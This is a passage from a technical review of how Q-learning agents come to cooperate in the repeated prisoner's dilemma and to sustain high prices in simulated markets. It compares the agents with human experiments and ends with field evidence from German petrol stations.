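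Kasberger and colleagues varied the payoffs and the discount factor, and compared the learners with people playing the same games. Sandholm and Crites did not vary either, so we can't learn from their results how incentives affect cooperation.

### Twelve games

The simulations use the games from the running example, with three values of R and four discount factors. In the baseline, the learners remember one round and use a learning rate of α = 0.15. Kasberger and colleagues trained 1,000 pairs of learners for each game until their strategies stopped changing, then froze the Q-tables, switched off exploration and recorded another 1,000 rounds. They did this for every combination of five learning rates, five amounts of exploration and three memory lengths, for a total of 900,000 simulations.

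They measure exploration by ν, the expected number of times that a table entry is updated purely by chance. The baseline is ν = 20. Exploration fades as ε = e^(−βt), but the appendix gives two baseline values for β. The parameter table lists 0.000521, which matches ν = 20 under their formula. A robustness check gives the baseline as 0.0000231, which corresponds to ν = 450. The schedule quoted earlier, with ε at 0.1 after 100,000 rounds and about 43,000 random actions per learner, uses the second value and is probably wrong for the baseline. With the first value, ε reaches 0.1 after about 4,400 rounds, and each learner takes about 1,900 random actions.

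Kasberger and colleagues ran laboratory sessions with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, using the four games with R of 40 or 48 and δ of 0.9 or 0.95. Participants played up to 15 matches, each against a randomly drawn member of a group of ten, and after every round the match continued with probability δ. Data for the other eight games came from earlier experiments.

The table shows how often players cooperated. The column for high exploration uses ν = 1,000, or about 96,000 random actions per learner.

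| δ | R | Q-learners, baseline | Q-learners, high exploration | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 48 | 3% | 0% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.35% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 31% | 27% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 32 | 9% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 39% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 48 | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 38% | 8% | 52% |
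| 0.95 | 40 | 55% | 85% | 83% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 60% | 91% | 88% |

(Kasberger and colleagues write that baseline cooperation never exceeds 60%, but their own table gives 66% for R = 48 and δ = 0.9.)

Cooperation mostly rises with both R and δ, for learners and for people. In the baseline, people cooperate more than learners in all twelve games, and the difference is statistically significant in eight. Some large gaps are not significant, including the 41-point gap at R = 40 and δ = 0.9. Each game has only six to eleven independent groups of people, and cooperation in that game also varies widely between pairs of learners. The standard deviation across pairs is 45 points, close to the maximum for an average of 39%, so most pairs must cooperate either nearly always or nearly never.

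### How learners come to alternate

At R = 48, baseline cooperation falls from 66% to 60% as δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95. This is mainly because the share of learners using win-shift, lose-shift, which produces cooperation in only half of the rounds, rises from 56% to 64%. The combined share using strategies that can cooperate in every round (always cooperate, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift) falls from 34% to 23%.

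Kasberger and colleagues trace win-shift, lose-shift to the first step in Bertrand and colleagues' self-play theorem, in which learners that always defect start cooperating after DD. When each learner has its own table, both have to make this switch at about the same time. In the theorem, the learners then start cooperating after CC too, if the table entry for cooperating there starts high enough. Kasberger and colleagues use low starting entries, which may be why so many of their learners never take this second step.

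Once the learners alternate, it is hard for them to discover that they could do better. Take R = 48 and δ = 0.9:

- Cooperating after DD and continuing to alternate is worth 371.1 points.
- Defecting after DD earns 50 and leads to DC. Both players then defect once and return to DD, so the correct value is 373.1.

The learner is therefore giving up only 2 points. To detect this loss, it needs an estimate of the DC row's value, which is about 359, that is accurate to within 2.2 points. If the estimate still reflects the earlier stage of permanent defection, it is 250, and the estimated value of defecting after DD is only 275.

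More generally, a DC row left over from permanent defection hides the better action if

δ²(R − P)/(1 − δ²) > T − R

This inequality fails in three of the twelve games, the two with δ = 0.5 and R below 48 and the one with δ = 0.75 and R = 32. No learner ended with win-shift, lose-shift in those three games, but at least one did in each of the other nine. The strategy is common only at R = 48, where the mistake reduces the payoff least. At δ = 0.95 its share is 2% for R = 32, 9% for R = 40 and 64% for R = 48.

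The fall in cooperation at R = 48 also depends on the starting table. Kasberger and colleagues tried several, and four of them used a constant payoff divided by 1 − δ:

| Constant payoff behind the starting entries | Cooperation at δ = 0.9 | Cooperation at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (baseline) | 66% | 60% |
| 12 | 66% | 63% |
| 31 | 67% | 68% |
| 50 | 67% | 75% |

Cooperation can fall as δ rises when the starting values are low, but not with the two higher starting values. Kasberger and colleagues' conclusion that the starting table matters little therefore holds for the overall pattern and for which strategies appear, but not for this effect of patience. The effect is likely due to patient learners moving away from their starting values more slowly. At α = 0.15, an update moves an entry 1.5% of the way toward its long-run value at δ = 0.9 and 0.75% at δ = 0.95, so a low start reduces cooperation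 for longer when δ is higher.

### More exploration helps only where cooperation is already attractive

Learners visit states like DC more often when they explore more. In the four games where δ is at least 0.9 and R is at least 40, win-stay, lose-shift becomes the most common strategy once ν reaches 100. Win-shift, lose-shift becomes less common at high ν but remains among the top three.

The effect of ν on cooperation varies by game. At δ = 0.95, raising ν from 20 to 1,000 increases cooperation from 55% to 85% at R = 40 but reduces it from 38% to 8% at R = 32, probably because win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium in the first game but not in the second. Better estimates help learners settle on this strategy when it is a best reply to itself and avoid it otherwise.

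Kasberger and colleagues also ran a version in which ε never falls below 0.05. For R = 48, cooperation reached 84% at δ = 0.9 and 92% at δ = 0.95. For R = 40, it reached 74% at δ = 0.95. It was below 16% in every other game, and at or near zero in most of them. Always-cooperate and win-stay-lose-shift became more common, while tit-for-tat and win-shift-lose-shift became less common.

The learning rate has no consistent effect. For the four most cooperative games, about 70% of learners always defect at α = 0.05, compared with about 20% at higher rates. Exploration may simply end too early for the slow learners. At δ = 0.9, each of their updates moves an entry only 0.5% of the way toward its long-run value, and each entry gets only about 20 updates purely by chance. Averaged over all games and amounts of exploration, a higher α slightly raises cooperation for learners with one round of memory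 and slightly lowers it when the average includes longer memories. (For R = 40 and δ = 0.9, the main text reports that cooperation halves when α rises to 0.25, while the appendix reports a similar fall when α drops to 0.05. The strategy data support the appendix, though both could be true.)

### Longer memory

Learners with longer memories have larger tables, so Kasberger and colleagues kept ν constant by making exploration last about four times as long for each extra round of memory. The results for R = 48 are:

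| Rounds remembered | δ = 0.75, baseline | δ = 0.75, high exploration | δ = 0.95, baseline | δ = 0.95, high exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 27% | 60% | 91% |
| 2 | 23% | 3% | 49% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 0% | 46% | 100% |

In the baseline, longer memory usually reduces cooperation, on average by about 3 points when learners remember two rounds and about 7 when they remember three. With high exploration, longer memory tends to make learners cooperate either almost always or almost never.

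Part of the baseline decline comes from longer versions of win-shift, lose-shift. The two-round version cooperates only if both players defected in both of the last two rounds. Two learners who use it repeat a cycle of one CC round and two DD rounds, so they cooperate in a third of rounds. Learners who use the three-round version cooperate in a quarter. At R = 48 and δ = 0.95, all versions together account for 64% of learners with one round of memory, 67% with two and 70% with three. The longer, less cooperative versions account for 41% of learners with two rounds of memory and 33% with three.

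There were too many possible strategies to classify every table by hand, so Kasberger and colleagues forced one learner to deviate in three rounds of a 50-round match and recorded how the other responded. They then estimated which mixture of 25 known strategies best explained the responses, allowing for some errors. For learners with one round of memory, this method gives nearly the same answer as reading the strategies directly from the tables. It fits learners with longer memories less well. In the most cooperative games with three rounds of memory, the estimated strategies do not match about one action in six, so many of these learners probably use strategies outside the 25.

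### Changing partners

Each of these learners trains with a single partner throughout, while the human players changed partners after each match. Kasberger and colleagues tested whether this explains the difference by ending each match with probability 1 − δ and adding a state for the first round of a match.

The results changed little when the same two learners started a new match each time. When ten learners swapped partners at random, which is closer to the procedure used with human players, the gap with humans widened. Cooperation fell below 10% in every game except those with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40.

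It also changed how the learners cooperated. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger, which almost no learner adopts with a fixed partner, became the main cooperative strategy. Both changes make sense given how the strategies work. To learn win-shift, lose-shift, two players have to begin cooperating after DD at about the same time, which is less likely when each keeps meeting different opponents. Grim trigger's weakness with a fixed partner is that one accidental defection can end cooperation for a very long time. With rematching, the damage lasts only until the next match, about 20 rounds on average at δ = 0.95. (Groups of ten also took longer to train, and Kasberger and colleagues note that this may account for some of the difference.)

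### How people cooperate

People use different strategies from the learners. In the four new human treatments, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and their more lenient variants account for 83–95% of estimated play. No one appears to use win-stay/lose-shift or win-shift/lose-shift. Some people also cooperate in games where the learners never do. At R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where no cooperative equilibrium exists, people cooperate 8% of the time.

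This difference doesn't seem to come from people using much longer histories. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder assume that experience affects only a person's first move in each match, and that later moves depend only on the previous round. Their simple model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that are harder to interpret. People also come to the laboratory with a lifetime of experience of cooperating, as Kasberger and colleagues point out, while a Q-learner starts with an uninformative table.

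The learners cooperated more than people in only a few settings, all with high exploration, high R and high δ. Learners with one round of memory did so only in the two games with δ = 0.95 and R of at least 40, by 2 and 4 points. But the human averages include early matches, when participants were still learning, while the learners' averages cover only play after training. In their last match, people cooperated 93% of the time in both games, compared with 85% and 91% for these learners. Only learners with longer memories cooperated more than people did in their last match. Those with two rounds of memory, for example, cooperated 97% and 100% of the time.

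### Equilibria that learners miss, and cooperation that is not an equilibrium

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift are both equilibria, yet the learners cooperate in 0.35% of rounds. People cooperate 60% of the time in the same game. Too little exploration can't explain the learners' result, because they don't cooperate at all when they explore more (ν = 1,000).

Differences in Q-values may explain this. If the opponent plays win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating after CC is worth only 1.25 points more than defecting, out of a total of 160. If the opponent always defects, defecting is worth 13 points more than cooperating. Ending cooperation therefore takes a much smaller error in the Q-values than ending defection. If the opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating after CC is worth 35 points more than defecting, but learners with a fixed partner rarely get back to CC while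 they are still exploring.

Learners also cooperate without playing a subgame-perfect equilibrium. At R = 32 and δ = 0.95, baseline learners cooperate 38% of the time, but none of them use grim trigger, the only cooperative strategy of the 16 that forms a subgame-perfect equilibrium there. Kasberger and colleagues describe win-stay, lose-shift as a subgame-perfect equilibrium in this game, but the threshold formula requires δ above 18/7, which is impossible because δ is below 1.

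Some of this play may still be a Nash equilibrium. Two tit-for-tat players who are already cooperating have no reason to deviate at this δ, because defecting would start a cycle of retaliation that lowers the defector's discounted payoff. Their strategies fail to be a subgame-perfect equilibrium only because of what they would do after a defection. The same is true of people who cooperate by playing tit-for-tat. Two win-shift, lose-shift players are in neither kind of equilibrium.

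Kasberger and colleagues conclude that learners with memory cooperate only if grim trigger is an equilibrium. The data fit this conclusion but are a weak test of it, because grim trigger is an equilibrium in all but one of the twelve games.

### Predicting cooperation from payoffs and patience

Economists who study human players often use a measure called sizeBAD, short for the size of the basin of attraction of always defect. Here the basin is a range of beliefs, not a set of starting tables. Suppose a player must choose between grim trigger and always defect, and believes that the opponent will choose grim trigger with probability p. Then sizeBAD is the value of p at which the two choices are equally good:

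sizeBAD = (P − S)/(P − S + G), where G = (δ(T − P) − (T − R))/(1 − δ)

The numerator is what a player loses by cooperating once with a defector. G is what the player gains by cooperating rather than defecting when the opponent plays grim trigger. A low sizeBAD means that cooperation is worth trying even if the opponent probably won't reciprocate. If grim trigger isn't an equilibrium, sizeBAD is defined as 1. Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues note in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2025) that controlled experiments support using sizeBAD to predict how people play the two-player game.

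| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The baseline learners almost always cooperate less in games with a larger sizeBAD. They also need cooperation to be safer than people do. They cooperate at most 3% of the time wherever sizeBAD exceeds 0.25, while people cooperate 60% of the time at 0.27 and 45% at 0.38. According to Kasberger and colleagues, Boczoń, Vespa and Wilson also found in a 2024 working paper that Q-learners with only two states cooperate less when sizeBAD is larger.

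*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2023) extends the measure to learners with one round of memory that never stop exploring. Schaefer ran 100 simulations of a million rounds for each of 150,000 parameter combinations, with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.1. He called a pair of strategies cooperative if it recovers from mutual defection and neither player is exploited more than half the time. In most cooperative pairs, both players used always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift or win-shift lose-shift, so the alternating pattern also occurs when exploration doesn't fade.

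His index comes from a model in which players use either grim trigger or always defect, and the more successful strategy spreads. Grim trigger spreads if its share of the population is above q, which equals sizeBAD, and shrinks if its share is below q. Schaefer pictures this as a hill with its peak at q and compares the drop on the cooperative side with the drop on the other side. He argues that this ratio contains information that sizeBAD leaves out. But if we work out the integrals, the ratio depends only on sizeBAD:

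(1 − q)³(1 + q) / (q³(2 − q))

What Schaefer adds is the level that this ratio has to reach. In his simulations, cooperative strategies begin to appear when it is about

δ/(1 − δ) × K(α) × ε

where K(α) is a factor that he estimated from the same simulations. It rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,430 at α = 0.1. More exploration and faster learning both make cooperation harder to reach. For a given sizeBAD, so does a higher δ, but a higher δ also lowers sizeBAD, and that effect is larger.

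The runs in which Kasberger and colleagues held ε at 0.05 or above independently test the formula. Their α of 0.15 is outside Schaefer's range, so the next table uses his factor for α = 0.1. The formula predicts cooperation when sizeBAD is below the limit in the second column. Each of the other cells gives sizeBAD, followed by the observed cooperation rate.

| δ | Limit on sizeBAD | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
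|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00: 0% | 0.72: 0% | 0.38: 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.81: 0% | 0.27: 0% | 0.16: 16% |
| 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.224: 0% | 0.094: 3% | 0.060: **84%** |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.102: 0.4% | 0.045: **74%** | 0.029: **92%** |

The formula identifies exactly the three games in which the learners mostly cooperate (in bold). Its predictions would change only if the factor at α = 0.15 were more than three times the factor at α = 0.1.

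Meylahn and Schäfer's rule, which compares the smallest gaps between Q-values, does worse here. It predicts that learners with R = 40 mostly defect at every discount factor, but at δ = 0.95 they cooperated 74% of the time. These learners explored much more at the start of training, so some may have started cooperating then and not yet stopped. Still, the result is evidence against applying the rule to learners more patient than those it was tested on.

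Schaefer also compared his learners with people in 24 experimental treatments. From the seventh match on, the correlation between the two sets of cooperation rates stayed above 0.8. He paired each treatment with the simulations that were closest on his own index, so the result depends partly on the index being right. Kasberger and colleagues' twelve games need no such pairing, and the correlation between their baseline learners and people is 0.87. Learners and people respond to R and δ in similar ways, but a correlation doesn't measure how much either group cooperates, and the average gap between their cooperation rates in these twelve games is 29 percentage points.

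## Pricing simulations and evidence from markets

Two competing sellers each earn more if both charge a high price, but each can gain by undercutting the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma with more than two actions. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learners compete in a simulated market of this kind, and much of the later debate is about their results.

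In their baseline market, the sellers offer similar but not identical products at a unit cost of 1. A seller that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells

q = e^((2 − p)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p)/0.25) + e^((2 − p′)/0.25))

and earns (p − 1) × q. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both charge 1.47. Their joint profit is highest when both charge 1.93. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, simplify the market by allowing only two prices. If these are 1.47 and 1.93, the demand formula gives a seller the following profits:

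| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.93 | R = 0.337 | S = 0.118 |
| Charge 1.47 | T = 0.368 | P = 0.223 |

This is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, so the earlier formulas apply. Grim trigger is an equilibrium for δ above 0.21, and win-stay, lose-shift is one for δ above 0.27. At δ = 0.95, sizeBAD is 0.047, almost the same as in the running example with R = 40.

Allowing prices between the competitive and monopoly levels makes undercutting more profitable. Against a rival that charges 1.93, the best price is about 1.66, which earns 0.41 instead of 0.368. This raises the discount factor threshold for grim trigger from 0.21 to 0.39. The sellers also have many more ways to cooperate, since any pair of these intermediate prices is a possible compromise.

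Calvano and colleagues gave each seller 15 prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.93. A learner that remembers both prices from the last round has 225 states and 3,375 table entries, compared with eight entries in the prisoner's dilemma. The number of possible strategies has 265 digits. With two rounds of memory, the table would have 759,375 entries.

### How high prices went

The main simulations use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and exploration fades slowly enough that random exploration alone updates each Q-table entry about 20 times. The table starts with the profits a seller would earn against a rival that picks prices at random. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of learners and stopped each pair once neither learner's greedy strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They repeated this for 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule.

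The profit gain is 0% at the one-round Nash equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly price. It averaged 85% in the main simulations and between 70% and 90% across the other combinations. Prices were further from the monopoly level than these percentages suggest, because profit barely changes with price near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge the same price, a gain of 85% corresponds to a price of about 1.77, roughly two-thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

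In 28% of the pairs, both sellers ended up charging the same constant price, and in 37% they charged different constant prices. The rest went through price cycles, most of which lasted two rounds. With three sellers the average gain fell to 64%, and with four it fell to 56%.

High prices alone do not show that the learners are deterring each other from undercutting. In an earlier simulation of competing producers, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and gave no weight to the future. Learners like these can't punish each other, so they had probably failed to find a more profitable action. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined the learners' strategies as well as their prices.

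### Forcing a price cut

Once the sellers' algorithms were trained, Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price for one round and then let both follow their learned strategies. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their earlier level after five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival's next price averaged about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. If the cut was small, both sellers charged less than the forced price in the next round, which would be odd if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

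The cut lowered the deviating seller's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. The sellers never adopted grim trigger. Similarly, almost no learner with a fixed partner adopted it in the prisoner's dilemma.

In 92% of the pairs of learned strategies, play returned to the pair's long-run prices from all 225 states.

### Sellers that take turns

*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018; journal version 2021) studies competing sellers that take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two rounds. Their products are identical and cost nothing to produce. The seller with the lower price serves the whole market, and demand equals 1 minus that price.

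On its turn, a seller's state is the rival's current price. The rival can't change that price until its next turn, so a seller can respond to a price cut without remembering earlier rounds. With seven prices, the table has only 49 entries.

Klein ran 1,000 pairs of learners for 500,000 rounds each, with α = 0.3 and δ = 0.95. Average profits ended up above a competitive benchmark but below the monopoly level. In 667 pairs, the learners reached a Nash equilibrium with a constant price above the competitive level, and in 241 of those pairs that price was the monopoly price.

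Klein also forced price cuts in those 241 pairs. Prices spiralled downward, and the seller that cut first lost money overall. In each pair, prices then jumped back to the monopoly level in one move. The pairs jumped at different times, so the average price across all pairs rose gradually.

With 25 prices, most pairs of sellers went through Edgeworth cycles, in which they undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the undercutting began again. The same seller made the increase every time, so its rival earned more. But average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

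A finer price grid makes undercutting more profitable, which may be one reason for the change. Two sellers at the monopoly price of 1/2 earn 0.125 each. With seven prices, a seller making the smallest possible cut, to 1/3, earns 0.222. With 25 prices, the smallest cut is to 11/24 and earns the seller 0.248.

### How often the strategies were best replies

Both papers test directly for Nash equilibrium by checking whether each learner's final strategy is a best reply to the other's.

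| Simulation | Table entries per learner | Pairs at a Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues, all pairs | 3,375 | 50.5% |
| Constant prices | 3,375 | 67% |
| Two-round price cycles | 3,375 | 29% |
| Longer price cycles | 3,375 | 2.5% |
| Klein, 7 prices | 49 | 66.7% |
| Klein, 25 prices | 625 | Almost none |

Even in the more favourable settings, between a third and a half of the pairs were not at a Nash equilibrium, but most learners came close. In Calvano and colleagues' main simulations, switching to a best reply would have raised a learner's discounted profit by only about 0.2% on average. Many of the failures occurred because learners had to choose prices from a grid, and a learner had chosen the price just above the best one instead of the price just below it, or the reverse.

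A forced price cut can be unprofitable in over 95% of cases even when only half of the pairs of learners are at an equilibrium, because each forced cut tests only one deviation. A learner fails the Nash test if any alternative plan would earn more, including charging a slightly higher price.

The Nash test covers only the prices the learners reach. When Calvano and colleagues extended it to all 225 states, the learners' strategies almost never formed a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The average loss over all states was about 1.8%, nine times the loss on the path of play. Learners rarely visit most of these states, so they have little chance to correct their Q-table entries for them.

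Equilibrium play and high profits are only weakly related. Pairs at a Nash equilibrium had an average profit gain of 85.4%, and the other pairs had an implied average of 84.4%, so a regulator who observed only profits could not tell the two groups apart.

Simulations reached equilibrium less often when the market was less stable. When one seller entered and left at random, staying for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds at a time, fewer than 10% of the simulations ended at a Nash equilibrium. The profit gain fell below 60% but was still far above zero.

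### Patience and memory

In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain falls smoothly as δ falls, from over 80% at high discount factors to 16% at δ = 0.35. The decline begins well above δ = 0.39, where grim trigger stops supporting the monopoly price, and there is no sudden drop at that point. A gain of 16% is close to competitive pricing, because sellers who round the Nash price up to the next price on the grid already gain 12%.

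When δ falls below 0.35, the gain rises slightly again, even though impatient sellers have less reason to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor's effect on learning speed, since a lower δ gives new profits more weight in each update. A learner that updates quickly while its rival is still exploring heavily forgets what it has learned. Separating the effect of learning speed from that of incentives would require lowering α along with δ.

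The profit gain also falls when δ is very close to 1, where Q-learning stops working well. Klein's learners consistently reach the competitive equilibrium at low δ. As δ rises, their profits increase but Nash play becomes less common, and both fall sharply when δ is very close to 1.

Calvano and colleagues' learners price almost competitively without memory, but the stateless sellers in Asker and colleagues' simulation keep prices high unless they also update the estimated values of actions they haven't taken. The two simulations differ in demand, the price grid and exploration, so memory isn't the only possible explanation for high prices.

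More memory does not always help, either. When Klein added the seller's own last price to the state, the table grew from 49 entries to 343. Profits rose moderately, but learning took longer and fewer pairs reached a Nash equilibrium. In his market, a seller needs only the rival's current price to punish undercutting.

### Why a high price can lock in

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove when prices above the competitive level become permanent. Their theorem covers any number of sellers with separate tables and one round of memory. The sellers explore by softmax for a fixed number of rounds and then always take the greedy action. Let π be what each seller earns per round when all of them charge a given high price. All sellers charge that price forever if, when exploration ends, every seller's table meets two conditions:

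- The high price has the largest entry both in the current state and in the state where everyone has just charged it.
- In the second of these states, no other price has an entry above π/(1 − δ), the value of charging the high price forever.

Under the first condition, every seller charges the high price in the first round after exploration ends, which puts them in the state where everyone has just charged it. In that state, each seller updates only its entry for the high price, and this entry moves toward π/(1 − δ). By the second condition, no other entry there is above that value, so the high price always keeps the highest entry. Sellers therefore never try another price, and never find out whether undercutting would have raised their profit.

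The conditions concern the sellers' estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose every entry starts at zero and all the sellers choose the high price in every round of exploration. The high price's entry in that state grows while all the others stay at zero, so both conditions hold. Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of this path, which proves that it can happen but gives little information about how often. With two sellers and 15 prices, their bound is at most 1 in 50,625.

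A second bound applies when the starting tables are filled with random numbers, which may happen to give the high price the largest entry in every state by a wide margin. With 15 prices, this bound is below 10^−529. It also requires the learning rates during exploration to add up to less than 1/4, a total that a learner with α = 0.15 exceeds in its second round. Both bounds cover only some of the ways sellers can end up at a high price, so the true probability may be far larger.

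The argument works for any price with a positive profit, even the competitive price if that is profitable. Which price becomes permanent therefore depends on chance during exploration. The bound is larger for more profitable prices, but this does not prove that the sellers are more likely to reach them.

Chica and colleagues also describe three kinds of strategy that can lie behind a permanent high price:

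- **Naive collusion** charges the high price whatever happened in the last round, like always cooperate. It is not an equilibrium unless the high price is already an equilibrium of a single round.
- **Grim trigger** uses the competitive price as its punishment. It is subgame-perfect if δ is at or above the usual threshold.
- **Increasing strategies** also respond to a deviation with the competitive price, but then climb back to the high price in steps.

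The third kind resembles the recovery after a forced price cut in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. For each kind, Chica and colleagues state the conditions the table must meet when exploration ends, but they do not show that learning tends to produce such tables. In the path that starts from zero, learning doesn't produce the punishments, because the sellers never visit the states where they would punish.

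This complements the folk theorem for learners, which assumes that the Q-tables start near accurate equilibrium values. Here the price is permanent even if the tables are badly wrong.

### Too slow to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' learners needed between about 400,000 and several million rounds to settle. With α = 0.125 and exploration fading at β = 0.00001 per round, they took 850,000 on average. A seller that changed its price once a minute would need 19 months, and one that changed it daily would need 2,300 years. (Exploration itself takes up much of this time. Calvano and colleagues write that the exploration rate is still 14% after 100,000 rounds in this setting, but their formula gives 37%.)

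Den Boer and colleagues consider the time Q-learning takes a fundamental problem. In their simulations with two prices, learners did not consistently arrive at strategies that reward high prices and punish low ones, and changing the learning rate or exploration schedule did not fix this. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective.

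At δ = 0.95, the first 100 rounds account for 99.4% of the total discounted weight. In Calvano and colleagues' main simulations, the learners choose at random more than 99.9% of the time in those rounds. The strategy a learner eventually learns therefore adds essentially nothing to its discounted profit, counted from the first round, which is the objective in its own update rule.

One reply is that the δ in the software need not be the firm's own discount factor. A firm that discounts profits by 5% a year still gives those earned after 19 months 92% of their full weight. Klein points out that the true discount factor would be very close to 1 if rounds are short, and that a designer may have to set a lower one because Q-learning fails so close to 1. This reply works for firms that change prices every minute, but not for those that change them daily. With a lower δ, the software also no longer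 maximises profits discounted at the firm's own rate.

Calvano and colleagues offer two further replies. Profits start to rise well before the strategies settle, and firms could train their software in a simulated market first. They tested the second idea by giving trained learners new partners and switching off exploration. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Training therefore helps, but most of what a learner has learned about cooperating applies only to its old partner.

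The new partners in this test had trained in the same market. Den Boer and colleagues cite work by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), who found that collusion breaks down when the real market differs from the training environment.

### Are the punishments real?

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied Q-learners that buy, store and sell energy, and found that they also kept prices above the competitive level. According to Chica and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer write that researchers in this line of work see the apparent punishments as possible by-products of learning with exploration that fades out. Epivent and Lambin (2024) reach a similar view. Den Boer and colleagues report that an earlier draft of Epivent and Lambin's paper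 found price patterns that suggest a failure to compete rather than collusion.

A false punishment can arise in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who use win-shift, lose-shift alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Suppose we force one of them to defect in a round in which both would have cooperated. The opponent defects in the next round, as it would have done anyway, and both cooperate in the round after that. The forced defection is profitable, even though the sequence looks like a punishment followed by forgiveness.

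Learners that charge constant prices can also produce such a pattern. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the learned prices are fairly competitive on average in states away from the long-run prices, so any disturbance is likely to lower prices for a while, even if neither learner has learned to deter undercutting. Den Boer and colleagues also show that strategies without a reward-punishment scheme can produce the observed price pattern.

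The path of prices after a forced price cut is therefore weak evidence of collusion. Whether the cut was profitable is better evidence, and the Nash test is better still. If the rival's response makes every deviation unprofitable, charging a high price is a best reply, regardless of how that response arose. About half of the pairs of learners in Calvano and colleagues' simulations meet this standard, so neither "collusion" nor "failure to learn" describes all of them.

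Insufficient exploration also doesn't explain the whole pattern. Within the range that Calvano and colleagues tested, more exploration made Nash play more common, and profits tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low. If the learners had simply failed to discover undercutting, more exploration should have lowered profits. (Reducing either parameter too far did eventually lower them.)

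All of these schedules still let exploration fall to zero. Meylahn and Schäfer's work on constant exploration is partly a response to this criticism. Their rule predicts that learners in the two-price market above would mostly compete, because win-stay, lose-shift would be more stable than always defect only at δ above 1.18, which is impossible. Schaefer's formula instead predicts cooperation at δ = 0.95, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1, because sizeBAD is 0.047, below the threshold of 0.069. Schaefer's formula did better for patient learners in the prisoner's dilemma, but neither rule was built for 15 prices.

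### Firms that choose their own software

A pair of strategies can be a Nash equilibrium even though a firm would do better with different software. Den Boer and colleagues argue that we should judge an algorithm by what the firm earns from it, including while it learns. They compared Q-learning with a simple alternative and found that Q-learning can perform very poorly.

Firms could also keep Q-learning but change its settings. Calvano and colleagues suggest studying a game in which firms choose the learning rate, the exploration schedule and perhaps the starting table. Carissimo and colleagues (2025), cited by Meylahn and Schäfer, have since analysed the choice of such settings as a "metagame" for memory-one learners in the prisoner's dilemma. In a metagame, each firm's payoff is what its learner earns given both firms' settings, and in equilibrium neither firm can gain by changing only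 its own settings. The Nash tests above don't check this, because they hold the rival's final strategy fixed, whereas the rival may learn a different strategy if a firm changes its settings before training.

Differences between firms can help or hurt cooperation. Siegieda and Zawisza extended Klein's market to sellers with unequal memories and found that the difference stabilised collusion (reported in Siegieda, 2026). By contrast, Den Boer and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov in which greater sophistication led learners to defect to competitive prices.

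Sometimes competing firms buy their pricing software from the same vendor, which chooses the settings for all of them, so the firms don't need to reach an equilibrium in their choice of settings. Chica and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Harrington (2022) that the vendor's most profitable design raises the industry's profit and makes consumers worse off.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, so field studies infer its effects from prices. The most important is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), who studied German petrol stations. According to Klein, who describes the method from a 2020 draft, the researchers had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they looked for changes in a station's pricing between 2016 and 2019 that suggested it had adopted some. They also corrected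 for the possibility that stations' reasons for adopting software would have affected their margins anyway.

Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. This is hard to explain if the software only helped stations predict demand or respond to costs, because stations without competitors would have benefited too. Where two stations competed, the rise was associated with both adopting, and averaged 28% in the 2020 draft. Margins also rose gradually, as one would expect if the software had to learn to keep prices high.

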